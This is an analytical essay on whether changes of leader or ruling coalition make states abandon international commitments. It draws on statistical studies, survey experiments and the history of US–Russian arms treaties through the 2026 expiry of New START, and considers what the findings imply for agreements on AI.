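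However, there are few cases. When the researchers let the effect differ between democracies and other states, the estimate was too imprecise to reveal any difference. They could not test changes of supporting coalition in democracies because there were only two such cases: Italy's withdrawal from Lebanon and Ireland's from Cyprus.

Elections also seem to matter separately from changes of leader. In the same data, democracies were more likely to leave a mission if they held a national election during it. In an earlier study of the Iraq coalition from 2003 to 2006, Tago (2009) found more withdrawals in election months but no clear effect of a new leader. Incumbents who fear losing may bring the troops home themselves.

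Pilster and colleagues left out the state leading each operation, reasoning that it has more at stake than its partners. Their result is therefore little help in predicting whether a great power will abandon a war that it leads. On that question they cite Koch and Sullivan (2010), who found that a change of ruling party makes democratic major powers more likely to withdraw from their own interventions without victory. This is one of the few findings specific to major powers, and it does not support the view that democracies carry on regardless of who is in office.

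### Leaving international organisations

*Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) provides the broadest record of withdrawals. It counts 387 from 1914 to 2022, identified by searching news archives, or three to four a year worldwide. The number has not risen in recent years, even though there are now many more organisations to leave. News coverage probably missed more of the early withdrawals than the recent ones. If so, the true trend is even less alarming than this count suggests.

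Governments threaten to leave international organizations much more often than they actually leave. By some calculations, they never carry out about 90% of these threats. In 2018 Trump threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, which coordinates international mail, won lower costs for the United States, and cancelled the withdrawal before the notice period ended. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas see withdrawal largely as a bargaining tactic. Withdrawal is more likely when a state's policies have drifted away from those of other members, and when its power is declining, because a declining state will have less leverage later.

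They found no systematic link between withdrawal and populist or nationalist governments. Such governments have been far more common than withdrawals, and many never withdraw from anything. A new government could still cause an exit by making its country an outlier, which may happen under many kinds of leaders.

They also did not find that states are more likely to leave organisations with tougher enforcement. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants an AI agreement with serious inspections. But states that dislike inspections may never join such organisations, in which case they would not appear in the data as leavers.

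About half of the states that withdraw later return, and the remaining members can usually carry on in the meantime. In a separate analysis of 532 organisations, von Borzyskowski and a co-author found that withdrawals in general do not cause an organisation's end, but that the exit of a founding member can hasten it. The withdrawal of economically powerful states seems to have helped organisations survive, often because the organisations reformed or the state came back. The most important case is the United States, which is an economic power and a founder of many organisations, so the two findings suggest opposite effects if it withdraws.

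### Why the best-known exits are American

During his first term, Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal, the Paris climate agreement, the Open Skies Treaty and UNESCO. These withdrawals seem to conflict with the finding that democracies are steady in their international commitments.

Part of the explanation is that researchers mostly counted other kinds of commitments. The Iran deal was neither an alliance nor an international organisation. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas count only bodies founded by treaty with at least three members, a secretariat and regular meetings, which excludes any arms treaty between Washington and Moscow. Leeds and Mattes did study alliances, and Trump's first term fits their results quite well. He repeatedly complained about NATO but stayed in it, and Congress voted overwhelmingly to support it.

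A few exits by one president are also too small a sample to overturn an average taken across many countries over a century, though one country could still be unusual. American exits get far more attention than, for example, a small country's exit from a fisheries body.

The president's power to withdraw from agreements unilaterally explains which commitments Trump dropped. Mattes notes that Congress stopped him from lifting sanctions on Russia. Nothing similar stopped him from leaving the Iran deal or, in practice, Open Skies. In a democracy where the executive needs permission to withdraw, the attempt can fail, as South Africa's attempt to leave the International Criminal Court did. But U.S. presidents could withdraw unilaterally long before 2017, so this power does not explain the timing of the exits.

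Polarisation might make international commitments less stable when leaders change. Mattes worries that if few voters remain in the middle, successive leaders will share fewer supporters and have less reason to moderate. Each side may also reverse the other's decisions simply because the other side made them. US membership of UNESCO looks like an example. Ronald Reagan, a Republican, took the country out in the 1980s. Bill Clinton, a Democrat, did not rejoin during his eight years in office, and George W. Bush, a Republican, did so in 2003. Since 2017, however, every change of party in the White House has led to a reversal. Trump left in 2018, Biden rejoined in 2023, and Trump has announced another withdrawal that takes effect on 31 December 2026.

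One organisation is weak evidence, and there are counterexamples. Biden kept Trump's trade war with China and carried out the withdrawal from Afghanistan that Trump had begun. Polarisation seems more likely to produce reversals where the parties' supporters disagree or care little than where both parties want the same voters.

The old pattern may also have ended too recently for the data to show it. The alliance study ends in 2001, and the data behind the 2022 book end in 2018, less than two years into Trump's first term. Leeds suggested in Rice University's *New Rice book* that Brexit and Trump's changes "may be exceptions". In January 2026 the second Trump administration announced plans to leave 66 international bodies, an unprecedented number. Only a handful of these are formal organisations of the kind that von Borzyskowski and Vabulas count, out of about 90 to which the United States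 belongs, but that is roughly as many withdrawals as all countries together used to make in a year.

Much of the puzzle probably arises because researchers counted different things and because the president is free to exit agreements. It is still unclear whether polarisation has made the United States less reliable, and more years of data would help answer that more than better statistical analysis of the existing data.

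### Why a new leader and a new policy may share a cause

All these studies face the problem that governments do not change at random. An unpopular war can lead to both a prime minister's fall and a troop withdrawal, and the two events will then occur together even if the new prime minister has no effect on the withdrawal.

An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose 400 countries have each sent troops abroad, half to unpopular wars and half to popular ones. Leaders lose office more often in unpopular wars. Whoever is in charge, 30% of countries leave unpopular wars early, compared with 5% for popular wars.

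| | Countries with a new leader that leave early | Countries with the same leader that leave early |
|---|---|---|
| Unpopular wars | 24 of 80 (30%) | 36 of 120 (30%) |
| Popular wars | 1 of 20 (5%) | 9 of 180 (5%) |
| All wars | 25 of 100 (25%) | 45 of 300 (15%) |

Within each type of war, a new leader has no effect. In the combined figures, a new leader appears to raise the chance of withdrawal by 10 percentage points, because most of the new leaders took over during unpopular wars. That is about the size of the effect that Pilster and colleagues found. They controlled for factors such as the mission's length, its distance from home and the number of troops, and also compared missions that were similar on the traits they could measure. But they did not control for how popular the mission was at home.

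An outside shock can also make a new leader seem responsible for a policy change. Within three months of Scholz becoming chancellor, Germany dropped its refusal to send weapons to Ukraine and promised a big rise in defence spending. Mattes attributes the change to Russia's invasion, which any chancellor would have faced, but simply matching new leaders with new policies would credit it to Scholz.

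Broken agreements may also cause changes of government rather than result from them. McGillivray and Smith's theory predicts that voters remove leaders whom other states have caught cheating.

Other biases hide real effects. Governments may refuse to sign agreements that they expect the other side's next leader to break, so the data contain mainly the agreements most likely to survive an election. Incumbents may also change policy before they leave office, in which case the successor seems to have changed nothing.

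Mehrl compares each pair of countries with itself over time, which removes any cause that stays constant, such as geography. It does not remove a cause that arises suddenly, like a war or a financial crisis, unless he has measured it or it affected every country alike. A leader's unexpected death would be a cleaner test, because its timing has little to do with policy. But a deputy from the same party or regime often takes over, so the supporting coalition stays the same. Very close elections might work better. A side that wins by a few thousand votes wins partly by luck, so researchers could compare how narrow winners from different parties treated similar commitments. But few important treaties have been at stake in such elections.

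### From ordinary agreements to rare ones

There is very little direct evidence for forecasting the fate of a nuclear treaty. New START came into force in 2011 and outlasted three changes of party in the White House before it expired in 2026. Three survivals are too few to show that the risk was low. If each change had carried a 60% chance of destroying the treaty, it would still have had about a 1 in 16 chance of surviving all three. Even 20 survivals in a row would be consistent with a risk of more than 10% each time.

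Averages over ordinary agreements are useful because there is little direct evidence on agreements about advanced AI and nuclear risk. A forecaster with no other information might start from the range in these studies, from almost no effect on arms orders to about 10 percentage points for troops in a joint war, and expect a new supporting coalition to matter more than a new leader backed by the same coalition. The forecaster would then have to adjust for the specific agreement.

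The three features that Leeds and Mattes used to choose their policy areas are a reasonable guide to which of their results apply to AI. Most US commitments on frontier AI resemble UN votes because they are non-binding and under the president's control. Democracies have been fairly steady in their UN votes, perhaps because few voters care about them. If AI comes to divide the parties' supporters, as trade does, the better comparison would be the trade results, in which democracies change course like non-democracies.

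An average also gives every exit the same weight. The 66 bodies on the American list include the International Lead and Zinc Study Group, and leaving it does not make a catastrophe more likely. The high rate of return is also less reassuring when the stakes are high. The United States was out of UNESCO for about twenty years and then for five, and could rejoin both times. But if a state left an agreement on nuclear weapons and built a bomb during a five-year absence, it would still know how to build one after it returned.

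## Survey experiments on reputation and on hawkish leaders

A survey experiment can separate the effect of a new leader from the effect of the events that brought the leader to power. Researchers write a short fictional scenario, called a vignette, and vary one detail, such as whether a country has a new leader. They randomly assign respondents to read different versions, so any systematic difference in the answers comes from that detail. The drawback is that respondents are usually members of the public judging a made-up crisis.

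### Does a reputation belong to the leader or the country?

McGillivray and Smith's model assumed that other states blame a leader for cheating and give the successor a fresh start. If they blame the country instead, a new government inherits its predecessor's bad reputation. In *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics*, Renshon, Dafoe and Huth tested whether a reputation for standing firm in a crisis attaches to the leader or the country. They did not test a reputation for keeping treaties, which might work differently.

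In August 2014, 1,804 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid jobs, read about a territorial dispute between countries A and B. The versions differed in whether A had stood firm or backed down in earlier crises, whether A's current leader had been in charge then, how much control that leader had over foreign policy, and which country was stronger. Respondents then estimated the chance that A would back down this time.

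On average, respondents put the chance that country A would stand firm at 80% if it had stood firm in earlier crises and at 35% if it had backed down, a gap of 45 percentage points. When A had changed leaders since those crises, the gap was still 35 points.

A change of leader mattered more when leaders had more power. When A's leader had complete control of foreign policy, the gap was 51 points under the same leader and 28 under a new one. Even then, more than half of the reputation outlasted the leader's time in office. The part tied to the leader was about 23 points, compared with 16 when the leader had very little control.

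A second experiment, in February 2015, replaced A and B with a detailed confrontation between the United States and Iran over Iran's nuclear programme. Past behaviour changed the estimates by 34 points. The part of this effect due to the leader was 11 points if Iran's leader had a lot of influence and 5 points if not.

Renshon and colleagues treated any reputation that survives a change of leader as the country's, though some of it may belong to the ruling party. Their experiments therefore can't show whether a new supporting coalition would do more than a new leader to repair a country's reputation.

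If observers blame whoever had the power to decide, other governments should hold Trump personally responsible for leaving the Iran deal, more than they would blame a president whose treaty the Senate had rejected. But they may also have learned that US law lets any president withdraw from such a deal, and that lesson would apply to Trump's successors too.

These results may not carry over well to foreign governments. A respondent reads a short text in which the earlier crises stand out, while a foreign ministry has intelligence reports and officials with years of experience of the other country. Renshon and colleagues expect governments to separate leader from country even more carefully than the public does, because they are better informed. They also accept that this knowledge might leave reputation with no influence at all, and they cite historical research by Press (2005), who found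 that leaders judged a rival's resolve by its power and interests rather than its past actions. Their own results slightly support this possibility, since both the overall effect and the leader's part shrank when the scenario became more detailed. The direction of the effects is probably more reliable than their size.

For treaties, there is evidence from real governments. *Damaged Relations* (Schmidt 2023) uses data on all treaties registered with the UN and finds that after a state withdraws from a treaty, the other members ratify fewer agreements with it. Schmidt argues that the withdrawal itself does this harm, rather than some underlying change, for example in domestic politics, that would have ended cooperation anyway. Schmidt attributes the drop to the other members' direct experience of the withdrawal, which suggests that withdrawing mostly damages a government's relations with the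 partners it has let down.

### Why voters trust a hawk who makes peace

Hawks are leaders who favour confrontation with rivals, while doves favour compromise. The idea that hawks find it easier to make peace goes back to Richard Nixon, a fervent anti-communist whose visit to Communist China in 1972 was a success at home. Voters know less about foreign rivals than their president does, so they have to guess why the president wants a deal. A hawk who wants one has probably seen good reasons for it, whereas a dove might want one whatever the facts.

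In a series of survey experiments, Mattes and Weeks (2019), in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, found that hawks are better placed at home than doves to begin a reconciliation. Mattes and Weeks (2018) describe one experiment from the spring of 2017, with a representative sample of 1,200 Americans. Respondents read about a fictional President Richards in a tense stand-off with China in the Arctic in 2027. The experiment randomly varied whether Richards was a hawk or a dove, and a Democrat or a Republican. Half the respondents read that he had withdrawn troops and cancelled military exercises, and the other half that he had kept the existing policy.

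The peaceful gesture was unpopular whether a hawk or a dove made it. Compared with keeping the existing policy, it raised disapproval by 35 points for a dove but only 12 for a hawk. Because the experiment also assigned the president's party at random, the 23-point difference comes from his reputation rather than his party label.

Respondents then learned how China had reacted. If China took advantage of the gesture, both kinds of president lost approval, the dove more than the hawk. If China responded with friendship, the hawk gained approval, but the dove still lost it.

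Citizens are the right people to survey, since the question is how voters judge their own president. It is harder to extend the results to a treaty, because Richards pulled back unilaterally, with no assurance that the other side would reciprocate. A treaty with good verification would give voters another reason to feel safe, so they might care less about who signed it.

### What a dove pays for the same treaty

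Treaties also have to pass the Senate, where most members know less than the president about a rival's intentions. *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz 2018) used a formal model and four historical cases to examine how doves get arms treaties approved.

In their model, a country spends a share *m* of its resources on its military and its rival spends a share *n*. Each politician in the country values the result at

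(1 − *m*) + *g* × *m* / (*m* + *n*).

The first term is what remains for civilian uses. The fraction *m* / (*m* + *n*) is the country's share of whatever the two states are competing for, and *g* is how much the politician cares about winning it. Hawks have a higher *g*.

Suppose both countries spend 25% and a treaty would bring both down to 10%. With invented values of *g*, the payoffs are:

| | No treaty | Both countries cut | The rival cheats and stays at 25% |
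|---|---|---|---|
| Dovish president (*g* = 0.64) | 1.07 | 1.22 | 1.08 |
| Senator with the deciding vote (*g* = 1) | 1.25 | 1.40 | 1.19 |
| Hawkish president (*g* = 1.44) | 1.47 | 1.62 | 1.31 |

Everyone gains if the rival complies. If the rival cheats, the senator and the hawk would have been better off without a treaty, but the dove still gains slightly, having wanted to spend less anyway. A hawk who knew that the rival would cheat would never sign, so the senator can infer from a hawk's signature that the treaty is safe. A dove would sign either way, so the senator has to guess whether the rival will comply. With these numbers, the senator will approve a dove's treaty only if the rival seems at least 30% likely to comply, even if the president knows that it will.

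Hawks also turn down deals that others would accept. If the rival offers to come down only to 16% in return for the same cut to 10%, the senator still gains from an honest deal (1.28 with it, 1.25 without), but the hawk loses (1.45 with it, 1.47 without) and won't sign. A more hawkish government may therefore offer fewer agreements but be better able to win approval for those it makes.

A dovish president can overcome this problem by persuading a hawkish senator with expertise in defence to endorse the treaty. That senator can ask for a concession in return, usually more spending on weapons that the treaty doesn't cover. This concession is the ratification premium. Other senators can still learn something about the treaty's safety from how much the president conceded, because the expert would demand more to endorse an unsafe treaty.

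Kreps and colleagues compare two pairs of treaties. In 1972 the Senate approved Nixon's treaty limiting missile defences by 88 votes to 2. Nixon had promised the military money for a new submarine and a new bomber, but his adviser Henry Kissinger later said they had been determined to fund these anyway. Seven years later Jimmy Carter needed the support of Sam Nunn, a hawkish Democrat, for a treaty on strategic weapons. Carter had asked for the defence budget to grow by 3% in real terms, but Nunn wanted at least 4 to 5%. On 12 December 1979 Carter announced growth of about 4%. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan later that month, and Carter withdrew the treaty.

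George W. Bush's 2002 treaty with Russia passed unanimously. New START, which Barack Obama signed eight years later with broadly similar terms, passed by 71 votes to 26, with the support of only about a third of Republicans. To get it passed, Obama had to commit $85 billion over ten years to modernising the nuclear arsenal.

The circumstances within each pair differed. Russia had invaded Georgia in 2008, which gave senators in 2010 a new reason for doubt, whoever was president. Republicans also had a partisan motive to deny Obama a success, which in the model has the same effect as sincere hawkishness. A Democrat with a tough reputation might therefore still have faced a premium. In Kreps and colleagues' longer record of arms agreements since 1945, all nine signed by Republican presidents eventually won approval, two of them after more than a decade, compared with four of the six signed by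 Democrats. With so few cases, the gap could easily be due to chance.

The premium also means that a dove's treaty may reduce arms by less than its limits suggest, because the extra spending offsets part of the cut. Nothing that Trump and Xi Jinping have announced on AI needs a Senate vote, so no such premium applies there for now. If a binding AI treaty did reach the Senate, few senators would know enough to judge whether it was safe. They might then rely on AI developers for an informed endorsement, and the developers could ask for something in return.

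### Foreign rivals may prefer doves

A hawkish reputation can reassure voters at home but make foreign leaders suspicious. Goldfien (2025), in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, argues that hawks' advantage in making deals depends on elections. Autocrats have no voters to convince, and the insiders who can remove them tend to know enough about foreign affairs to judge a deal for themselves. Dovish autocrats are therefore free to pursue compromise, and foreign leaders like dealing with someone who plainly wants an agreement.

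Goldfien's two cases, Ronald Reagan with Mikhail Gorbachev and Israel's Menachem Begin with Egypt's Anwar Sadat, each paired an elected hawk with an unelected dove. Both ended in better relations, so they don't show how often similar pairs have failed.

Survey evidence also suggests that doves have an advantage abroad. In a 2021 experiment, Americans read that a Russian leader had closed one of Russia's Arctic bases. When the United States was stronger in the region, about 30% wanted to close US bases in return if the leader was a hawk, compared with about 46% if he was a dove. When Russia was stronger, fewer than one in five wanted to reciprocate, and the leader's reputation made almost no difference.

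If Russians and Chinese react to American leaders in the same way, a hawkish US president could have the votes at home for a deal and still fail to get one because the other side suspects a trick.

### How the public reacts to an exit

Leaving an agreement can change what a leader's own supporters think of it. The political scientists Sabrina Arias and Lotem Bassan-Nygate describe experiments on this in *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?* (Good Authority, 2026). In early January 2025, just before Trump's second inauguration, some Americans in their survey read that experts expected the United States to leave the Paris climate agreement. Others read that it would probably stay, or that the outcome was uncertain. Those told to expect an exit supported the agreement less, and the effect was particularly clear among Republicans.

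After Trump announced the exit on 20 January, the researchers surveyed some of the same people again and found Republican support 9.3 points lower than before. This comparison was not randomized, so other news from those weeks may explain part of the drop, though the result agrees with the experiment.

Americans are already split by party over leaving arms agreements. Tufts University's *Polarization, the Open Skies Treaty, and the Future of U.S. Treaty Commitments* cites polls in which 73% of Republicans supported leaving the treaty on intermediate-range missiles and 74% of Democrats opposed it. If an exit also turns the president's supporters further against an agreement, a later president of the same party will find it harder to rejoin.

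Arias and Bassan-Nygate found a much smaller effect abroad. Argentines who read about the American exit from the Paris Agreement became slightly less concerned about the climate, but their support for the agreement barely changed. Support fell when they read that Argentina itself might leave.

People whose safety depends on American promises may react more strongly. An experiment surveyed 2,973 people in Britain, Germany and Sweden in late October 2024, when the US election was too close to call. Some read that Trump was likely to win and would not protect allies that spent too little on defence. Others read that Kamala Harris was likely to win and would stand by NATO, and a control group read nothing about the election. The Trump forecast made people more willing to raise defence spending, less willing to keep cooperating through NATO, and less confident that allies would defend them.

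Each forecast came with that candidate's position on NATO, so the experiment can't show whether people were reacting to the likely winner or to the threat to abandon them. The text also stated that the United States could not be trusted on defence under Trump, which a foreign government would have to infer from what a president says and does.

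## US–Russian arms treaties under successive governments

Washington and Moscow have made and left arms treaties for decades, so their record can supplement experiments on invented crises. In the mid-1980s, the Soviet leader changed while the American president stayed the same. Since 2000, the reverse has mostly been true. Vladimir Putin has led Russia except for four years as prime minister under his ally Dmitry Medvedev, while the White House has changed party five times. Any claim about what the losing side would have done is a judgement, but sometimes there is good evidence for it.

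### Gorbachev and the INF Treaty

In November 1981, Ronald Reagan offered to cancel a planned deployment of intermediate-range missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped all of its own. Leonid Brezhnev refused, and so did the next two Soviet leaders. Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks in November 1983, when the first American missiles arrived. Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985, and in December 1987 he and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles, more than two thirds of them Soviet.

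Gorbachev changed Soviet arms policy more than the statistical studies would lead one to expect from a leader of the same party and regime as his predecessors. He accepted foreign inspectors at Soviet missile bases and dropped the demand to count British and French missiles. In 1987 he also stopped insisting that any deal include limits on Reagan's missile defence programme.

Konstantin Chernenko, the previous leader, died of illness, so arms policy did not cause the succession. But the Politburo did not choose his successor at random, and it may have wanted someone energetic because the economy was already in trouble.

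Some of the thaw had also begun before Gorbachev took power. The two governments had agreed in January 1985 to resume talks, and the American missiles in Europe gave Moscow a reason to bargain that it had lacked in 1981. Another Soviet leader would probably have negotiated and might have accepted a partial limit, but the total ban with intrusive inspections seems to owe a lot to Gorbachev personally.

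Reagan's reputation as a hawk also helped, as the experiments on hawks and doves would predict. The Senate approved the INF Treaty by 93 votes to 5. Walter Mondale, the Democrat Reagan beat in 1984, supported a nuclear freeze and would presumably have signed the same deal, but he might have found the Senate harder to persuade.

### The exit from the ABM Treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted defences against long-range missiles. The idea was that if neither side could protect itself from retaliation, neither would strike first or need ever more missiles to overcome the other's defences. George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal in December 2001, and the United States left six months later. Bush argued that the Cold War was over and that the country needed protection against a small attack by terrorists or a hostile state with a few missiles. He did not base the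 decision on Russian cheating.

Bush had won the presidency in 2000 by only 537 votes in Florida, a margin small enough for luck to have decided it. His opponent, Al Gore, would have faced much the same pressure on the treaty. Congress had voted by large majorities in 1999 to deploy a national missile defence as soon as the technology allowed. Bill Clinton signed that law and asked Russia to amend the treaty, but Putin refused, and Clinton left the decision to his successor. Gore wanted a limited system and preferred to keep negotiating, so he would probably have stayed in the treaty for at least some years. An election therefore more plausibly decided this American exit than any other.

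The US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty at first seemed to do little damage. Putin called it a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia, and three weeks before it took effect he and Bush signed a new treaty to reduce deployed warheads. But the day after it took effect, Russia abandoned START II, which had not yet entered into force and would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles.

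In 2018 Putin unveiled several new weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-armed torpedo, and presented them as Russia's answer to the American exit from the ABM Treaty. He had an interest in blaming Washington, and Russia might have built some of them anyway. In *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, DiNanno (2026), the US under secretary of state for arms control, cited both weapons as evidence that the limits Washington and Moscow had agreed in 2010 were out of date. If Putin's account is even partly true, the Trump administration was dealing in 2026 with a consequence of Bush's decision to leave the treaty.

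### The exits from the INF and Open Skies treaties

In 2014 the Obama administration publicly accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that the INF Treaty banned. Russia denied it and made accusations of its own, including that American missile-defence launchers in Europe could fire banned missiles. Obama stayed in the treaty and pressed Russia to comply. By early 2017 US officials believed that Russia had begun to deploy the missile. Donald Trump withdrew from the treaty in August 2019 with NATO's support. DiNanno says that Trump left the INF and Open Skies treaties because Russian violations had put the United States at an intolerable disadvantage. China was another consideration, since it had never joined the INF Treaty and had built many missiles of the kind the treaty banned.

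Hillary Clinton, Trump's opponent in 2016, would probably have waited longer to leave the treaty, as Obama did. But Obama had little time to respond once the missiles were in the field and not just in testing. Joe Biden did not restore the ban, which also suggests that the exit reflected more than Trump's preferences. In 2024, under Biden, US forces took a launcher called Typhon to an exercise in the Philippines. The treaty would have prohibited the launcher, as the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) points out. The 2016 election may therefore have affected when the United States left the treaty more than whether it left.

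The first Trump administration withdrew from the Open Skies Treaty, citing Russian restrictions on observation flights over Kaliningrad and near Russia's border with Georgia's breakaway regions. Biden criticised the withdrawal as a candidate, but in May 2021 his administration told Russia that the United States would not rejoin, also citing Russian non-compliance.

### How New START worked

Obama and Medvedev signed New START in April 2010, and it came into force in February 2011. The Quincy Institute lists its three limits for each country:

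- 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, meaning warheads on weapons of intercontinental range
- 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers
- 800 missile launchers and bombers in total, including those not deployed

The last limit made it harder for either side to keep spare launchers and expand quickly. An earlier treaty had assigned a standard number of warheads to each type of missile. Under New START, the two sides counted the warheads actually on the missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, so inspectors had to check in person. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits?* puts the number of inspections at eighteen a year. The rules were detailed enough to list flashlights and two rolls of adhesive tape among the equipment inspectors could bring.

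The two countries also exchanged data, promised not to interfere with each other's satellites and met in a standing commission to settle disputes. Michael Elliott, who represented the US military in the negotiations, warns that without inspections, intelligence estimates of Russian forces become less precise and commanders ask for more weapons to be safe.

New START had large gaps. It counted each bomber as one warhead, however many the bomber could carry. Partly for this reason, Schneider (2026), in *No Extension of the New START Treaty?*, estimates that the United States could have deployed about 2,200 warheads without breaking the limit. The treaty also left out short-range nuclear weapons, of which Russia has many more than the United States.

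The 2008 election probably made little difference to whether a treaty like New START would exist. Inspections under the earlier START treaty were due to end in December 2009, so any president had a reason to replace them. John McCain, who lost to Obama, had also campaigned on reducing nuclear arsenals with Russia, although he later voted against New START in the Senate.

### Extension in 2021 and suspension in 2023

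New START had a ten-year term and could be extended once, by up to five years. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, Trump offered a short extension in the last months of 2020 if Russia froze its total number of warheads and accepted new verification. Moscow was willing to consider a one-year freeze but not the new verification. Biden and Putin agreed to the full five-year extension in February 2021, two days before the treaty would have expired.

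The 2021 extension of New START depended more clearly on a US election than any other step in the treaty's history. If Trump had won in 2020, the treaty would probably have lapsed or been extended for only a year. A one-year extension would have come up for renewal in early 2022, just as Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine.

However, the treaty was only partly carried out during the extra five years. The two countries had suspended inspections in 2020 because of COVID-19, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative says that Russia refused when the United States tried to restart them in the second half of 2022. Data exchanges continued for only about two years after the extension.

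In February 2023, Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START. He said that Russia would not resume it until the United States ended its support for Ukraine and brought Britain and France into arms talks. Russia stopped sharing data, and the United States then did the same. Putin still promised to observe the treaty's numerical limits, and Russia seems largely to have done so. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* cites a US finding from January 2025 that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024. The United States had high confidence that Russia had not exceeded it by a large amount.

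Putin agreed to extend New START in 2021 and suspended Russia's participation in 2023, both while Biden was president. Russia formally remained a party to the treaty after the suspension. The war in Ukraine explains the suspension much better than any change of government does. Nobody can test Trump's claim that the war would never have begun if he had been president. A president who cut aid to Ukraine might have kept the inspections going, though with serious harm to Ukraine.

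### Putin's offer and the expiry

On 22 September 2025, Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for a year after the treaty expires if the United States did the same. He did not offer to restore inspections or data exchanges. In The Moscow Times' *It Doesn't Really Cost Much to Russia* (2025), the American analyst John Erath connects the offer with Putin's wish for a favourable end to the war in Ukraine. Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, sees it mainly as an attempt to improve the mood.

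Trump said that Russia's proposal sounded like a good idea. But *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Russia's foreign ministry confirmed on 4 February 2026 that it had received no formal reply. That night, Trump's envoys Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner, in Abu Dhabi for talks on Ukraine, discussed with Russian officials whether both countries could informally observe New START's limits for at least six months. *U.S. and Russia agree to observe New START nuclear pact after expiration* (Axios, 2026) reports that the State Department's arms control officials took no active part.

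New START expired on 5 February 2026. Trump called it a badly negotiated deal that Russia was violating and asked for a new, modernised treaty. The Kremlin said the two sides had reached an "understanding" in Abu Dhabi, but the White House press secretary said she knew of no deal. Twelve days later Christopher Yeaw, a senior State Department official, said the same.

No American government could have extended New START again, because the treaty allowed only one extension. The Congressional Research Service's *Extension of New START Central Limits* (2026) notes that the United States and Russia had not negotiated a successor since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) describes the war and American concern about China's growing arsenal as key obstacles. The only decision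 left to Trump was whether to accept a political commitment without verification.

Kamala Harris might have responded differently to Putin's offer, but she probably would not have accepted it unconditionally. Pranay Vaddi, who directed arms control policy in Biden's White House, said in June 2024 that the United States might need to deploy more warheads in the coming years if its rivals' arsenals kept growing. The Biden administration did not order an increase. After leaving office, Vaddi argued in RUSI's *Beware Russia Bearing Arms Control Gifts* that the offer deserved serious consideration but not automatic acceptance. A Harris administration might have asked for some verification and for talks on a new treaty, which is roughly what the Council on Foreign Relations' *Putin's Nuclear Offer* recommended.

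Putin might never have made Harris the offer, though. Since 2023, Russia had refused to discuss nuclear weapons separately from the rest of its relationship with the United States, and Harris would probably have kept arming Ukraine. New START would almost certainly have expired under either president, so the election may have affected only what came after the treaty.

The limits stayed partly in effect for a time after they expired. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said on 11 February that Russia would respect them for as long as the United States did. Such a promise can fail without a change of government in either country. After the INF Treaty ended, Russia announced a moratorium on deploying the missiles it had banned, but in August 2025 it declared the moratorium over, citing American deployments.

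### The dispute over a treaty with one rival

The Trump administration argues mainly that New START limited the United States and Russia but not China. In *The next era of nuclear arms control*, Secretary of State Rubio (2026) says that China's stockpile grew from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600 warheads and will pass 1,000 by 2030. He concludes that a future agreement has to cover both Russia and China. DiNanno adds that New START covered almost all deployed American nuclear weapons but only a fraction of Russia's.

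US officials also distrust promises that they cannot check. In 1991 George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev each announced deep cuts in short-range nuclear weapons, without a treaty or inspections. DiNanno says that only the United States kept its word. Most outside estimates put Russia's stock of these weapons far below the Soviet level of 1991, but several times the size of America's. Schneider, a former Pentagon official, thinks it likely that Russia has secretly loaded extra warheads since the last US inspection in March 2020. He argues that accepting Russia's offer would have weakened American deterrence at a time when China might attack Taiwan and Russia might attack NATO.

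Critics reply that the United States can already deter any adversary with its more than 1,550 warheads on nearly 700 missiles and bombers (Arms Control Association, *The End of New START and What's Next?*, 2026), and that adding more will lead Russia and China to respond. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the US team that negotiated New START, warned the Senate that Russia might add warheads faster than the United States could. Washington would then face a Russian build-up on top of the Chinese one.

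Both countries hold warheads in storage that they could "upload", or load onto existing missiles and bombers. The Federation of American Scientists gives rough estimates of how many each could add:

| Where the extra warheads would go | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | Up to 400 | About 400 |
| Submarines | 400 to 500 in practice | 200 to 300 |
| Bombers | Up to 800 | Hundreds |

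Loading bombers would take days or weeks, while loading American submarines would take many months because each submarine has to return to port. By these figures, the United States would end up ahead, though Schneider believes they undercount Russia's warheads.

The China argument is a good reason not to sign another ten-year treaty with the same limits, but a weaker reason to refuse a one-year pledge. By Rubio's own figures, China will have far fewer warheads in 2027 than the United States or Russia, and the United States could have spent the year preparing to put more warheads on its existing missiles. Either side could also have dropped the pledge as soon as the other exceeded the limits.

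The objection about verification has more force, since satellite images can't show how many warheads a missile carries. But American intelligence detected a possible small excess in 2024 without any inspections, so Russia would have risked discovery if it had cheated on a large scale. The case for a conditional yes looks somewhat stronger than the case for not answering, although a year of unverified limits would have been a modest gain.

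### Bringing China into the talks

Three US administrations in a row have tried to discuss nuclear weapons with China. In 2020 the first Trump administration invited China to join talks with Russia in Vienna, but China declined. Biden's officials met Chinese counterparts in November 2023, but China broke off the talks in July 2024, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. Trump raised "denuclearization" with Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026 and said the response was very positive. China's foreign minister did not mention nuclear arms control in his own account (Davenport, 2026, *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*).

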